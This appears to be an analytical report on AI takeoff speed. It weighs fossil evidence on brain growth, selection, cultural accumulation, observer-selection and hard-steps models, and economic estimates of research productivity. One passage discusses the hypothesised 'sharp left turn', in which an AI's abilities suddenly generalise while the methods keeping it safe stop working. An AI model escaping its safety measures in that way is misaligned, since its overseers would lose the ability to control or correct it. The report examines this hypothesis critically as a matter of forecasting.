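Brain volume is useful evidence only if it is related to what a brain can do. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel developed a way to estimate the number of cells in a brain by breaking tissue down into a uniform liquid and counting the nuclei in samples. Her group estimated that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, close to the number expected for a primate brain of that size. Among primates, the number of neurons rises roughly in proportion to brain mass. Larger rodent brains have larger, more thinly spread neurons, so a rodent would need a brain of about 35 kg to have as many neurons as a human.

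By neuron count, the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. Doubling a primate's brain tissue roughly doubles its neurons, so larger brains do not bring diminishing returns in neurons. Additional neurons may still bring diminishing returns in ability. Yudkowsky cites a correlation of about 0.3 between brain size and measured IQ among living people, so differences in size account for only about 9% of the variation in IQ, and childhood nutrition may explain part of that. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, *Homo floresiensis*, a species about a meter tall, made sophisticated tools with a brain of around 430 ml. Its brain was no larger than that of *Australopithecus*.

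Yudkowsky thinks that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies in the brain's algorithms. He concludes from brain size only that evolution did not need a hundredfold larger brain to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens*. This is evidence against models in which every worthwhile gain takes many times more hardware, but much weaker evidence against an ordinary logarithmic curve. Brain volume grew from 446 to 1,499 ml, or about 1.7 doublings, which would add about 1.7 points of ability on a base-2 logarithmic curve. Without a scale of intelligence, nobody can say whether that would be a large or a small share of the real gain.

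### Energy, birth and where selection stops

The long period without growth suggests, contrary to Yudkowsky's reading of human evolution, that selection may have raised intelligence until the benefits of further gains no longer outweighed the drawbacks. Brains use a great deal of energy, and *Shrunken Social Brains?* describes diet as apparently the main predictor of brain size in primates. A baby's head also has to fit through the birth canal. If intelligence stopped increasing because more of it brought little benefit, returns might already be poor at the human level.

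The usual reply is that these limits apply only to bodies, since a computer is not born and does not share its energy with an immune system. Yudkowsky accepts that difficult births are enough to explain why nobody has a head three times the normal size, but he doubts that human heads have reached the limit. Some people have larger heads than average and their mothers survived giving birth to them, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people today. He concludes that selection for larger brains has not been strong in very recent evolution. If so, difficult births cannot fully explain why growth stopped, and the benefit of a larger brain may also have declined.

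Selection stops enlarging the brain at a size that depends on the energy penalty as well as the benefit, so the same brain size could be consistent with very different gains for a machine with a smaller penalty. The logarithmic and square-root curves from the earlier example show this. Suppose each unit of energy the brain uses lowers reproductive success by 0.05 units. The best brain then uses 20 units if the benefit of x units is ln(x), and also if it is 0.447√x. Now suppose the penalty falls to a tenth of that. On the logarithmic curve, the best brain uses 200 units and the benefit rises by 2.3. On the square-root curve, it uses 2,000 units and the benefit rises by 18.

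The reply therefore refutes the argument that intelligence cannot go much further because human brains stopped growing. It does not show how much further intelligence would go without bodily limits, or what resources that would take.

### The missing half of the calculation

A return is an output divided by an input. Here the output is the gain in intelligence, with brain size as a rough substitute, and the input is selection for cognition, which nobody has observed.

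In milliliters per million years, brain growth was about twice as fast after *Homo ergaster* as before. If selection for cognition was equally strong in both periods, each unit of selection produced twice as much growth in the second. If selection doubled, the return stayed the same. If selection tripled, the return fell by a third. The skulls would be identical in all three cases. Yudkowsky accepts that selection on brains probably intensified, but whether returns rose, stayed the same or fell depends on how much it intensified.

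Püschel and colleagues infer from the different growth rates that selection for larger brains was stronger in some species than in others. They may be right, but this kind of estimate can't show whether returns diminished. If selection is judged by how fast brains grew, dividing growth by selection will give a constant return whatever the truth is. They also note that accelerating growth fits theories in which brains and culture, technology or language reinforced each other. In that case, selection for larger brains would have strengthened as brains grew.

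Selection may not even have acted on brain size directly. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, built a mathematical model that reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven hominid species. In the model, brains expand because of a genetic correlation with ovarian follicles that are nearly ready to release eggs late in development, not because of direct selection for brain size. The correlation arises when individuals face a challenging environment and apparently also have a culture that accumulates knowledge. If this is roughly what happened, Yudkowsky's energy argument is weaker, because brains can grow without selection favoring extra brain tissue. Matching the fossils does not prove a model correct, though. The model tested in *Why did the human brain size evolve?* also follows the rise in brain size fairly well, but its later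 decline begins about 180,000 years ago, far earlier than the real one.

Time is a poor substitute for the missing input. Gingerich estimates that brain size changed by about 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, close to the median in field studies of living species. Over the whole 3.19 million years, the net rate was only 0.00011 standard deviations per generation. With constant growth at the short-term rate, the full increase of about 13 standard deviations would have taken 87 generations, or some 2,200 years. No population could keep that up, and the short-term figure probably includes noise from comparisons of individual skulls. It drops to 0.003 when Gingerich groups the skulls by period and smooths the series, but even at that rate the increase would have taken only about 110,000 years. Brain size must have stayed level or moved back and forth for most of the three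 million years, so the length of the record is weak evidence of how hard the gains were.

### Mutations and existing variants

Yudkowsky tried to get around this problem with formulas for the spread of mutations. He argued that if the benefits of successive mutations had fallen steeply, the mutations would not have spread. But the advantage s in those formulas is an advantage in offspring, so it depends both on how much a mutation improves thinking and on how many extra offspring that improvement brings.

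Suppose that an early mutation adds ten units of ability and that each unit brings 0.3% more offspring. Then s is 3%, and the mutation has a 6% chance of spreading. Much later, a mutation adds only one unit, but each unit now brings 3% more offspring. Both s and the chance of spreading are the same as before, although the cognitive gain is 90% smaller. This can happen whenever thinking becomes more important for survival or reproduction, not only under sexual selection, which Yudkowsky treats as an exception.

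The formulas also assume that a mutation starts from a single copy, but selection can also act on variants that are already common. In the earlier table, a new mutation with an advantage of 0.03% had a 0.06% chance of spreading to everyone. If a variant with the same advantage already makes up a fifth of the gene copies in a population of 10,000, its chance is 91%, according to a standard formula by the geneticist Motoo Kimura.

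A population can also change without any variant spreading to everyone. Tattersall and colleagues point out that most traits depend on many genes, and that small shifts in many of them can add up. Animal breeders estimate how much a trait changes per generation by multiplying its heritability (the share of its variation due to inherited differences) by how far the parents are above the population's average. With a heritability of 0.5 and parents only 0.01 standard deviations above average, the trait rises by 0.005 standard deviations per generation. At that rate it rises by a full standard deviation in 200 generations, or about 5,000 years, even if each variant has a tiny effect.

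Existing variants eventually run out, and over a million years new mutations have to replace them. Yudkowsky's lower limit therefore applies to some extent over long periods, but only to the gain in offspring, and the gain in ability could have fallen much further.

### A million years of handaxes

Stone tools give some evidence of ability that does not depend on brain volume. According to Tattersall and colleagues, one or more australopith species were making tools before about 2.8 million years ago, which living great apes cannot do. Australopith brains did not grow as a result. Handaxes appeared between 1.78 and 1.6 million years ago, during Gingerich's first phase of growth. For roughly the next million years, toolmakers refined the handaxe but left very little evidence of other new ideas. Throwing spears, stone points attached to handles and purpose-built shelters came next, all during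 the time of the larger-brained *Homo heidelbergensis*, which had appeared by about 600,000 years ago. Symbolic behavior began about 100,000 years ago, well after *Homo sapiens* appeared and without a further increase in brain size.

At least two of the largest changes in behavior, the first stone tools and symbolic thought, therefore happened without matching brain growth. This makes brain volume a doubtful measure of the output as well. Tools are also an imperfect measure of intelligence, because they depend on what people learned from each other, what stone was available and what survives in the ground. *Through Time and Across Traits* finds quantitative data for only three kinds of trait: brain volume, the size of stone tools and the distance over which people carried raw materials. Brain volume is the only one of the three with published statistical fits that distinguish growth from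 random change.

The long period of handaxes overlaps Gingerich's second plateau in brain size, from 1.5 million to 700,000 years ago. This is the closest thing in the record to a speed bump, although it lies below the human level. Selection may not have favored larger brains or better tools during those 32,000 generations, or further gains may have required a rare change and resumed only once it had occurred. The skulls and tools would look the same either way, and Gingerich finds no simple explanation in the climate, other animals or hominid behavior for when the plateau began and ended.

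## Why might evolution be a poor guide to AI?

Even a complete record of how human intelligence evolved would be evidence about AI only if the same causes operate when people build machines. Two arguments about AI takeoff depend on this assumption. Yudkowsky's main argument is that gains in intelligence did not become steeply harder as evolution approached the human level, so AI should not stall at that level. The second argument is that humans and chimpanzees have very similar brains, yet only humans have been to the Moon. If a small change to a brain had such large effects, a small change to an AI might too, and AI progress might include a sudden jump. An objection can defeat one of these arguments without defeating the other.

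### Selection for other abilities

Christiano answered the argument from chimpanzees in a 2018 blog post. A chimpanzee's survival and reproduction depend very little on designing technology, doing science or building on what earlier generations learned. Natural selection therefore did little to improve those abilities, and simple changes to the chimpanzee brain that would have greatly improved them may have gone unused for millions of years. Once such abilities led to more offspring, they improved quickly. According to Issawiki's *Changing selection pressures argument*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo named this argument in 2020.

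Christiano gave two reasons why evolution selected for these abilities so late. Selection favors a trait for its immediate effects, regardless of its benefits many generations later. It also acts mainly through individuals, and a person who teaches a neighbor gains very little from it, even though sharing knowledge may benefit the group enormously. AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems from the start and keep testing for usefulness, so they should find the simple improvements early. Christiano therefore expected usefulness to rise fairly steadily, although abilities that nobody was working on might still improve suddenly.

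One defender of the argument compared this history to that of a physics student who needs abstract algebra for general relativity. Years of physics make the algebra easy to pick up, so the student's knowledge of algebra leaps after a long flat stretch, while their knowledge of physics rises steadily throughout. Someone who had studied algebra from the beginning would not have made such a leap.

If Christiano is right, Yudkowsky's main argument is also weaker, because the first gains from a new kind of effort are often the easiest. Selection may have begun to favor language and culture strongly only in the last two million years or so. The rapid progress of that period would then reflect these easy early gains. AI developers have worked on language and reasoning for decades, so they may already be well past that stage.

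In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo (2020) read Christiano's argument as depending on two claims. The first is that simple changes could have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, which Ngo thought 50% likely. The second is that AI developers will continually pursue every simple and powerful change to their systems, which he thought 30% likely.

On the first question, Ngo gave a 45% probability that other animals lack cultural skills mainly because, as Christiano proposed, selection did not act directly on those skills. Language, for example, is useful only if others understand it, and listeners need some reason to trust speakers. But altruism faces similar obstacles and has evolved in many animals, perhaps starting among relatives, so it is odd that something as valuable as culture has not. He gave 15% to the possibility that cultural skills are too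 complex for animals to acquire without other human abilities.

The remaining 40% went to the idea that culture is of little use to an animal until its memory and social skills are already good. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p. On average, the first mistake comes at attempt 1/(1 − p), which is the 10th if p is 90%, the 20th if it is 95% and the 100th if it is 99%. A small improvement in memory could therefore make culture far more valuable. In that case, AI might make a similar jump even if developers had been pursuing the right abilities all along. A reader of the post objected that some skills, such as catching a fish, are easier to copy than others, such as building a house. If each skill becomes learnable at a different point, the number of skills a group can keep may grow smoothly. Ngo called this a good point, but thought that accurate copying would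 matter more where one skill depends on another.

On the second question, Ngo recalled that AI researchers had dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about their limitations. He saw reasons to expect more oversights of this kind. Developers choose a training procedure, which then sets the network's internal values, and nobody understands those values in detail. Developers may also be unable to specify the ability they want, so they train on something easy to measure and hope that the rest follows, as happened with the language model GPT-3. Much like natural selection, they would then be putting strong pressure on one thing and little on the ability that matters.

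Growing computing power could make an overlooked idea more disruptive. If an idea is worth a fixed 100 units of computing, it doubles the resources of a developer who has 100 units but adds only 1% to those of a developer with 10,000. If it instead makes every unit ten times as productive, it is worth an extra 900 units to the first developer and 90,000 to the second. Ngo suspected that AI had moved from ideas that add a fixed amount towards ideas that multiply what a developer already has.

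Another reader multiplied the two probabilities, got a 15% chance that Christiano's argument holds, and asked why Ngo had moved only slightly towards a very fast takeoff. Ngo answered that after so many layers of argument he was no longer confident that these were the right questions. A third reader thought the second question was the wrong one, because Christiano's point was about what developers select for and doesn't require them to search well. On this view, even clumsy developers who keep whatever proves most useful will see usefulness rise gradually. This reader and Ngo thought that breeding monkeys for progress towards a technological civilization would settle much of the matter, though nobody can run that experiment. The reader expected the monkeys' path to be much smoother than the human one, and Ngo leaned slightly the other way.

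Christiano's argument is more convincing for abilities that developers can measure and customers will pay for. Ngo himself gives a reason to expect smooth progress in these abilities. An incomplete AI is still valuable because people can do the parts of a job that it can't, whereas an animal has to do everything for itself. Ngo's reply is stronger for abilities that are hard to measure or that depend on an unfashionable idea. Christiano's argument is therefore some evidence against a sudden jump, but not against a fast takeoff.

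### Knowledge that outlives the people who discover it

A "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields while the methods that kept it safe stop working. People who expect one often cite human evolution as a precedent. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) replies that the jump in human abilities came from overcoming a single bottleneck. Most animals, Pope argues, pass on only their genes, so what they learn during their lives dies with them. Humans overcame this when they began to pass on knowledge through culture.

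Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives, culture advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. He assumes that a brain adjusts itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation, while selection adjusts the genes once. He also treats one adjustment to a brain as equal to one generation of selection. This is little more than a guess, although he thinks the brain's adjustments are probably more effective.

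Pope argues that AI training has no comparable waste to eliminate. Developers put most of their computing power into one large model, rather than training millions, deleting them all and slightly changing the design for the next batch. They often train new models from scratch, but each uses so much more computing than the last that reusing the earlier work would make little difference. If every model takes ten times as much computing as the one before, all the earlier models together took only about 11% as much as the newest. Even if every model takes only twice as much, the earlier ones together took about the same as the newest, so perfect reuse would double the total, which is far less than a factor of 100,000.

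Many anthropologists and psychologists, notably Joseph Henrich, also attribute human success mainly to accumulated culture rather than to the power of individual brains. Small children are far better than chimpanzees at learning by imitation, but not much better at tasks that need working memory or an understanding of physical objects. The dates also suggest that a better brain was not enough by itself, since *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago and writing several thousand years after that.

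Critics dispute the claim that other animals waste nearly everything they learn, because many animals learn by imitating their parents. In two regions of the monkey cortex, about 10% of neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another do the same, which may help it to imitate. If passing on knowledge was so valuable and monkeys already had some of the machinery for it, selection should have favored monkeys that did more of it.

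One critic suggested that the decisive change was the start of cultural evolution, in which practices spread from brain to brain, people varied them, and the more successful ones outlasted their users. This second evolutionary search was much faster than the genetic one and led to advantages such as trade and a more flexible language. It might have begun with one specific invention, just as a computer program may do nothing until its last line is written. If so, an AI system could also find an invention with large and sudden effects. Another reader defended Pope by arguing that imitation without symbolic language can't transmit general knowledge about the world. But that would make language the invention that was needed, which is close to the critic's view.

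As Pope says, his conclusion depends on knowing what caused the human jump, and nobody knows this well enough. But he does show that a plausible cause has no clear counterpart in AI training, so the jump is weak evidence for a similar one in AI.

Culture also raises a problem for Yudkowsky's argument, one he considered in 2013. Humans are far more numerous than chimpanzees and communicate much better. The more these two advantages explain humans' gains over chimpanzees, the less of those gains can be credited to better brains. If the ability to accumulate knowledge is a threshold that a species crosses only once, making an AI more intelligent than people may bring a much smaller gain than the one that separated people from chimpanzees.

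He answers that humans may have barely crossed the threshold. They can talk, but they can't copy a complete skill from one brain to another, or produce a thousand copies of Einstein who share their thoughts. AI systems might do both. He then gives the other side's reply, that crossing the threshold may bring larger gains than all later improvements. Suppose that a civilization's success depends on its largest shared body of thinking. If 100 million people share nothing, the largest body is one person's thinking. If 1% of everyone's thinking accumulates, it equals the thinking of a million people, and if 99% accumulates, 99 million. Going from no sharing to 1% multiplies the total by a million, and going from 1% to 99% multiplies it by only 99.

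On these assumptions, a thousand AI systems that shared everything could each draw on the thinking of 1,000 people, far less than the million that humanity gets from sharing 1%. But 100 million such systems would have a hundred times as much to draw on as humanity does. The benefit of sharing depends on how many copies the available chips can run, and it would be smaller if the copies had many of the same thoughts, which is the stepping-on-toes effect again. Yudkowsky objects that the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing did, which is hard to explain if the first crossing mattered most. This is suggestive, but many other things contributed to the industrial growth that followed.

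At the time of Pope's post, AI systems wasted much of what they learned. A user could explain something new to OpenAI's GPT-4, but the lesson would not carry over to another conversation. If developers can build systems that keep such lessons and pool them across all their copies, AI may get its own gain from accumulated knowledge. Pope also thinks AI systems could cause a fast takeoff by helping with AI research or by seeking out training data that teaches them useful skills, though he expects both to be less abrupt than the arrival of human culture.

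A second one-time gain could be generality. People can grasp ideas that chimpanzees cannot represent, such as the number 37. Perhaps any mind past this point can understand everything there is to understand, and a superhuman AI would only be faster. In principle, for example, an immortal person with enough paper could simulate the brain of the mathematician John von Neumann by hand. Yudkowsky replies that a person who can't learn linear algebra still wouldn't understand it after carrying out the simulation. Some people fail to learn linear algebra, so there is room for better thinking above the human threshold.

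More generally, he points out that each gain happens only once, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, yet new gains have kept coming. He finds it hard to believe that such a young species has already passed all the important thresholds. That is a good reason to expect further gains, but it doesn't show how much work lies between one and the next.

### Easy for selection, hard for engineers

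Yudkowsky uses the example of the freely rotating wheel to support his claim that no step should be harder for engineers than it was for natural selection. Selection can produce a wheel at molecular scale, since ATP synthase, a molecule that cells use to store energy in usable form, has a part that rotates freely. But selection has almost never produced a wheel in larger structures, which have to grow from tissue.

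One example cannot establish a claim about every step, and the same paper contains an apparent counterexample. When Yudkowsky wrote it, engineers had not yet built a machine that could fully reproduce itself, although every bacterium can. By contrast, complex cells and many-celled bodies each took about a billion years to evolve, while engineers have had no comparable trouble making complicated things out of complicated parts.

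The claim might still be true, since selection may have needed hundreds of millions of years to produce self-reproducing life and engineers have been trying for less than a century. But a limit that long, like the earlier one of 1.8 million years, rules out almost no timetable for AI.

Tasks that animals find easy are a better test. A chess program beat the world champion in 1997, when no robot could cross a cluttered room as well as a mouse. The roboticist Hans Moravec had already explained why. Natural selection has refined sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so animals see and move without apparent effort, although both are very difficult. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people find it hard mainly because their brains have had little time to adapt to it.

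This pattern counts against the idea that AI will repeat the stages of evolution, because machines mastered some recently evolved human abilities before much older ones. But it also supports Yudkowsky, because if the most recently evolved abilities are the easiest to engineer, the short time between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens* is a sign that engineers will find that step easy too.

The support is limited, because chess programs got their results without anything like general intelligence. Later language systems learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which already contained the results of human thought, while natural selection had nothing similar to work from. Learning from people could make the human level unusually easy to reach and the levels above it harder, since nobody has written the text that a more intelligent author would produce. Developers might avoid this slowdown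 by having systems learn from trial and error instead. The fossil record contains no information about such a slowdown, because the slowdown would come from the way people train AI.

Developers could in principle avoid the mismatch by copying evolution. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) estimated the computing power this would take. They counted about 10^25 neurons in all the animals alive at one time. A simple simulation takes about 1,000 calculations per second for each neuron. Simulating a billion years in one year means running it a billion times faster than real time. Multiplying these gives 10^37 calculations per second, which lies within their range of 10^31 to 10^44. The fastest computer at that time reached 10^16. They cite a tenfold improvement every 6.7 years, and another century at that rate would have brought the fastest computer to about 10^31,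 the bottom of the range.

Engineers trying to repeat evolution could reduce the work by testing directly for intelligence. Much of natural selection acted on other things, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems. But Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether testing directly would reduce the work by a factor of 10^5 or 10^25. The alternative is to trust that engineers will find a quicker method. They point out that this trust needs support from outside the evolutionary argument, and that someone with enough confidence in engineers doesn't need the argument at all.

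The objection that AI development and evolution may have different difficulty curves applies equally to optimistic and pessimistic uses of evolution. A smooth stretch in the evolution of the brain does not mean that AI developers will have one, and the million years in which handaxes barely changed are no reason to expect a long delay in AI. Estimates of takeoff speed have to come from evidence about AI itself.

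### What our own existence can tell us

Anyone who asks how hard it was for intelligence to evolve must live on a planet where it did. Shulman and Bostrom describe two extreme possibilities. Human-level intelligence might evolve on most planets with life, or it might take so much luck that it evolves on only one in 10^1000 of them. In both cases, everyone able to ask the question would find that intelligence had evolved on their own planet. The fact that it evolved on Earth therefore cannot, on its own, show that it evolves easily.

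Philosophers disagree about how strong this objection is, because they disagree about what people may infer from their own existence. Suppose a fair coin toss determines whether ten people will exist (heads) or a thousand (tails), each in a numbered room. One of them learns that she is in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, she should reason as if she were a random member of the group that exists. Her being in those rooms was certain under heads and had a 1% chance under tails, so she should now consider heads 100 times as likely as tails.

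The Self-Indication Assumption adds that her existence is itself evidence for possibilities with more people. Tails was therefore 100 times as likely as heads before she learned her room number, and learning it makes the two equally likely. Applied to evolution, the assumption multiplies the odds that intelligence is common by 10^1000, which would nearly eliminate the objection. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will be unwilling to settle a question about biology with so little biological evidence. The assumption would also make it certain that infinitely many observers exist, if there was any chance of that to begin with.

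Under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, evidence is useful only if observers were not bound to find it. Intelligence in other branches of the tree of life is one example. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses also evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. The human line separated from that of crows about 300 million years ago and from that of elephants about 100 million years ago, and both groups contain impressively intelligent animals. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Humans could have evolved even if these other animals had not become intelligent, so their intelligence is evidence that complex learning and tool use are not extraordinarily hard to evolve from a simple nervous system.

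It doesn't show how easily nervous systems evolve, because all these animals inherited theirs, and the first may have taken great luck. It also doesn't show how hard it is to get from a crow's intelligence to a human's. In slides on the same subject, Shulman lists three possibilities that fit the facts. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, the last step from animals such as chimpanzees and crows may be very hard, or the common ancestor may by luck have had a type of brain that was easy to extend. We can't choose between them based on the absence of a second human-level species, because the first may prevent others from evolving, and humans have already outlasted every other hominid.

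Dates are the other kind of evidence that survives. The physicist Brandon Carter developed the idea of a hard step, one that would take longer on average than a planet stays habitable. Robin Hanson illustrated its consequences by imagining people who have one hour to open five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, so almost everyone fails. In one successful attempt, the times were 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The last three times were similar, even though those locks differ in difficulty by a factor of up to 100, because only people who opened every lock quickly could finish within the hour.

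The time left over is more informative. If a planet has to pass n hard steps in sequence, the chance of finishing within a time t is proportional to t^n. Hanson assumed that Earth would remain habitable for another 1.1 billion years, so about 4.4 billion of its 5.5 billion habitable years have passed. Among planets that complete all the steps in time, the share that finish as early as Earth did is therefore (4.4/5.5)^n, or 0.8^n.

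| Number of hard steps | Share of successful planets that finish as early as Earth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | about 1% |
| 100 | about 1 in 5 billion |

Earth's history is compatible with a handful of hard steps, but not with a hundred. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that luck can't have sped up the whole course of evolution, and that at most one hard step fell within the six million years since humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor. Yudkowsky considers the time between *Australopithecus* and *Homo sapiens* too short for even one.

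His conclusion holds if the step could not have happened before *Australopithecus* existed. If there were seven hard steps in all, the chance of completing one within about four million years of its becoming possible is only about 1 in 200. But many earlier animals may have had brains that would have served equally well. The breakthrough could then have come at any time over hundreds of millions of years, and it would still look recent to the species it produced. Carter held a similar view. According to Nautilus' *We Might Not Be So Strange*, his two candidates for hard steps were the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development". Brains grew separately in at least three hominid lineages, which makes it less likely that larger brains required extraordinary luck, but language and symbolic thought may still have required it.

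There may also have been no hard steps. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024), Mills, Macalady and colleagues propose that Earth's surface was at first unsuitable for humans and for some of the stages that led to them, such as complex cells and animals. In their account, each stage followed once conditions allowed it, and humans appeared relatively quickly after the last change. Evolution would then have taken so long because the planet had to change first, and the delay would not measure how improbable the biology was.

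Observer selection therefore weakens Yudkowsky's argument less than it weakens a general claim that intelligence is easy to evolve, because he relies on the most recent stretch of evolution, where the dates leave the least room for luck. But the remaining evidence doesn't rule out diminishing returns. A step counts as hard in these models only if it would take more than about 5.5 billion years on average, so none of these tests would reveal it if each gain in intelligence had taken twice as much selection as the one before.

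## Has research become less productive in other technologies?

Nobody recorded how strongly natural selection favored intelligence, so we cannot tell from human evolution whether each gain took more selection than the last. Technology is easier to test because companies publish their research spending, and farmers, drug regulators and chipmakers record the results. Economists can use these figures to calculate research productivity, which is the rate of progress divided by the research effort behind it. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) did this for computer chips, crops, medicine, individual firms and the whole US economy. In nearly every case, they found that research effort had risen steeply while research productivity had fallen.

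### Measuring progress and effort

Bloom and his co-authors measure progress as a percentage growth rate. If researchers raise wheat yields by 2% this year and 2% next year, the rate of progress has stayed the same, even though the second increase adds slightly more grain. If the second 2% took twice as many researchers, research productivity has halved. To measure effort, they divide research spending by the pay of highly educated workers. This gives roughly the number of researchers the money could hire, so a pay rise does not count as extra research.

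For the US economy, progress means growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the amounts of labor and capital do not explain. Research effort has grown about 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has fallen by almost half. Research productivity has therefore fallen by a factor of about 41.

Research productivity also fell in narrower fields. Research on corn, soybean, cotton and wheat seeds grew by a factor of 6 to 23 from 1969 to 2009, while yields rose by only about 1% to 1.5% a year. Drug research grew about ninefold between 1970 and 2015, but the number of new drugs approved each year less than doubled, so research productivity fell to about a fifth of its earlier level. The economists also compared the research spending of companies listed on US stock markets with the growth of each company's sales, workforce or market value. Research productivity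 fell in more than 85% of the companies, by around 10% a year on average.

They also estimated the fishing-out effect β for several fields, assuming that λ is 1, so r is simply 1 divided by β.

| Measure of progress | Period | Growth in research effort | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor density of chips | 1971 to 2014 | 18 times | 0.2 | 5 |
| US total factor productivity | since the 1930s | 23 times | 3.1 | 0.32 |
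| Cotton yields | 1969 to 2009 | 11 times | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| Soybean yields | 1969 to 2009 | 23 times | 6.3 | 0.16 |
| Wheat yields | 1969 to 2009 | 6 times | 6.8 | 0.15 |
| Corn yields | 1969 to 2009 | 23 times | 7.2 | 0.14 |

Ideas became harder to find in all six rows, but r is about 36 times as high for chips as for corn. This variation makes it hard to predict the returns to AI research from the returns to research in general.

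### Eighteen times the effort

The density of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. At that rate, density doubled about 21.5 times between 1971 and 2014, a roughly three-million-fold increase. Research effort rose 18-fold over the same period, or about 4.2 doublings. Dividing 21.5 by 4.2 gives an r of about 5, meaning that each doubling of research effort came with about five doublings of density.

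*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) calls this the naive method. It works best when effort and progress both grow at steady exponential rates. In the growth equation from the start of the report, the proportional growth rate of A is E^λ / A^β. If that rate is constant, E^λ and A^β must be growing equally fast, so λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of A. Therefore r, which is λ/β, equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of effort.

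Returns to chip research diminished. Each doubling of density took about 14% more researchers than the one before. If the industry had kept its 1971 workforce, and if λ is 1, density would have doubled only about ten times by 2014, making chips about a thousand times as dense instead of three million times.

An r of 5 is nevertheless far above 1, the threshold above which progress speeds itself up. If chips could have done the work of chip researchers, with research effort rising in proportion to density, each doubling would have come sooner than the last. Chips of that period could not do this work, and greater density would not automatically have made them better at research. But the steep fall in research productivity is compatible with returns high enough for an explosion.

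Yudkowsky had noticed the same pattern in 2013. Intel's spending on research and factories had grown exponentially, but the power of its processors had grown faster. He credited Carl Shulman with observing that Intel does not employ 343 million people, as it would if its workforce had grown as fast as its processors' power.

The smooth doubling of chip density is poor evidence that each step was only slightly harder than the last. Yudkowsky suggests that Intel may have adjusted its research budget to keep up with what the industry expected of Moore's law, even if the difficulty rose unevenly. If so, a sudden increase in difficulty would have appeared as a jump in spending rather than in chip density. An 18-fold rise in research effort over 43 years rules out an increase that multiplied the required effort a thousandfold, but a smaller one could be hidden in the total.

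### How reliable are the estimates?

In their survey, Erdil and colleagues applied several methods to the figures for the US economy. Between 1948 and 2014, total factor productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, so the naive method gives an r of 0.27. A statistical model that allows for random variation gave 0.25, and the original estimate was 0.32, so all three values are well below 1.

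However, the data provide little evidence that research causes productivity growth. Effort and productivity both rose throughout the period, with a correlation of 0.974, so the 67 annual observations are only as useful as about three independent ones for estimating λ and β separately. The best fit had λ at 1.33 and β at 5.42, but with very large margins of error. A standard test can't reject a λ of zero, which would mean that adding researchers has no effect on progress (p = 0.13). Erdil and colleagues conclude that anyone who believes more researchers drove American productivity growth must believe it for other reasons.

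It would be strange if research had nothing to do with new technology. But the data are weak, which is a problem for both sides of the takeoff debate. Sceptics can't treat an r of 0.27 as firmly established. Forecasters who expect millions of AI researchers to transform the economy need λ to be well above zero, and these data don't show that it is.

Two reviews of earlier estimates, which Erdil and colleagues also cite, found only weakly diminishing returns to a larger stock of ideas but fairly strongly diminishing returns to research effort. Ideas may therefore seem harder to find partly because of the stepping-on-toes effect. If λ is 0.5, for instance, an r of 0.27 implies a β of about 1.9 instead of 3.7. The threshold for self-accelerating progress depends on r, the ratio of λ to β, so a lower β would not bring progress closer to the threshold if λ is lower in proportion.

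### Who counts as a researcher?

In a new field, the estimate of r can depend heavily on which researchers are counted. Few people worked on the best chess programs at first, so their number could grow many times over while the number working on game-playing programs in general grew much less. Counting only the people who worked on the best chess programs therefore makes effort appear to rise faster and gives a lower r.

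For crops, the estimates depend heavily on which research is counted. The figures in the table include only research meant to make the plants themselves more productive. When Bloom and his co-authors added research on protecting crops from pests and disease, β for corn fell from 7.2 to 4.5, and research productivity for cotton rose slightly instead of falling. Broader counts are not always better, because they can include work that had little to do with the result, but the exact value of r for a crop is clearly uncertain.

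The data probably also leave out some relevant work. Bloom and his co-authors gave up on measuring research productivity in lighting because research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all made lighting cheaper, and they could not assemble all the relevant spending. Software depends on computing power for experiments as well as on programmers. If the missing inputs grew faster than the recorded ones, total effort grew more than recorded and the true r is lower than estimated.

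Falling researcher ability would have the opposite effect. If the most talented people become researchers first, an expanding field has to hire less able people, so dividing spending by average pay overstates how much useful effort it has added. Erdil and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Ekerdt and Wu that makes this argument. Yudkowsky suspected that social factors reduce the average scientist's contribution about as fast as the number of scientists grows. If so, science could employ more and more people and still make about the same progress each year, without ideas getting any harder to find.

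This could explain part of the decline but probably not most of it. US research effort grew almost 30-fold between 1948 and 2014, while total factor productivity grew about 2.5-fold. For r to be 1, useful effort must also have grown only 2.5-fold, so the average researcher in 2014 would have contributed less than a tenth as much as one in 1948. If the average contribution instead fell by half, r would rise only from 0.27 to about 0.34, which is still below 1. For chips, where r is already above 1, the same fall would raise it from about 5 to nearly 7.

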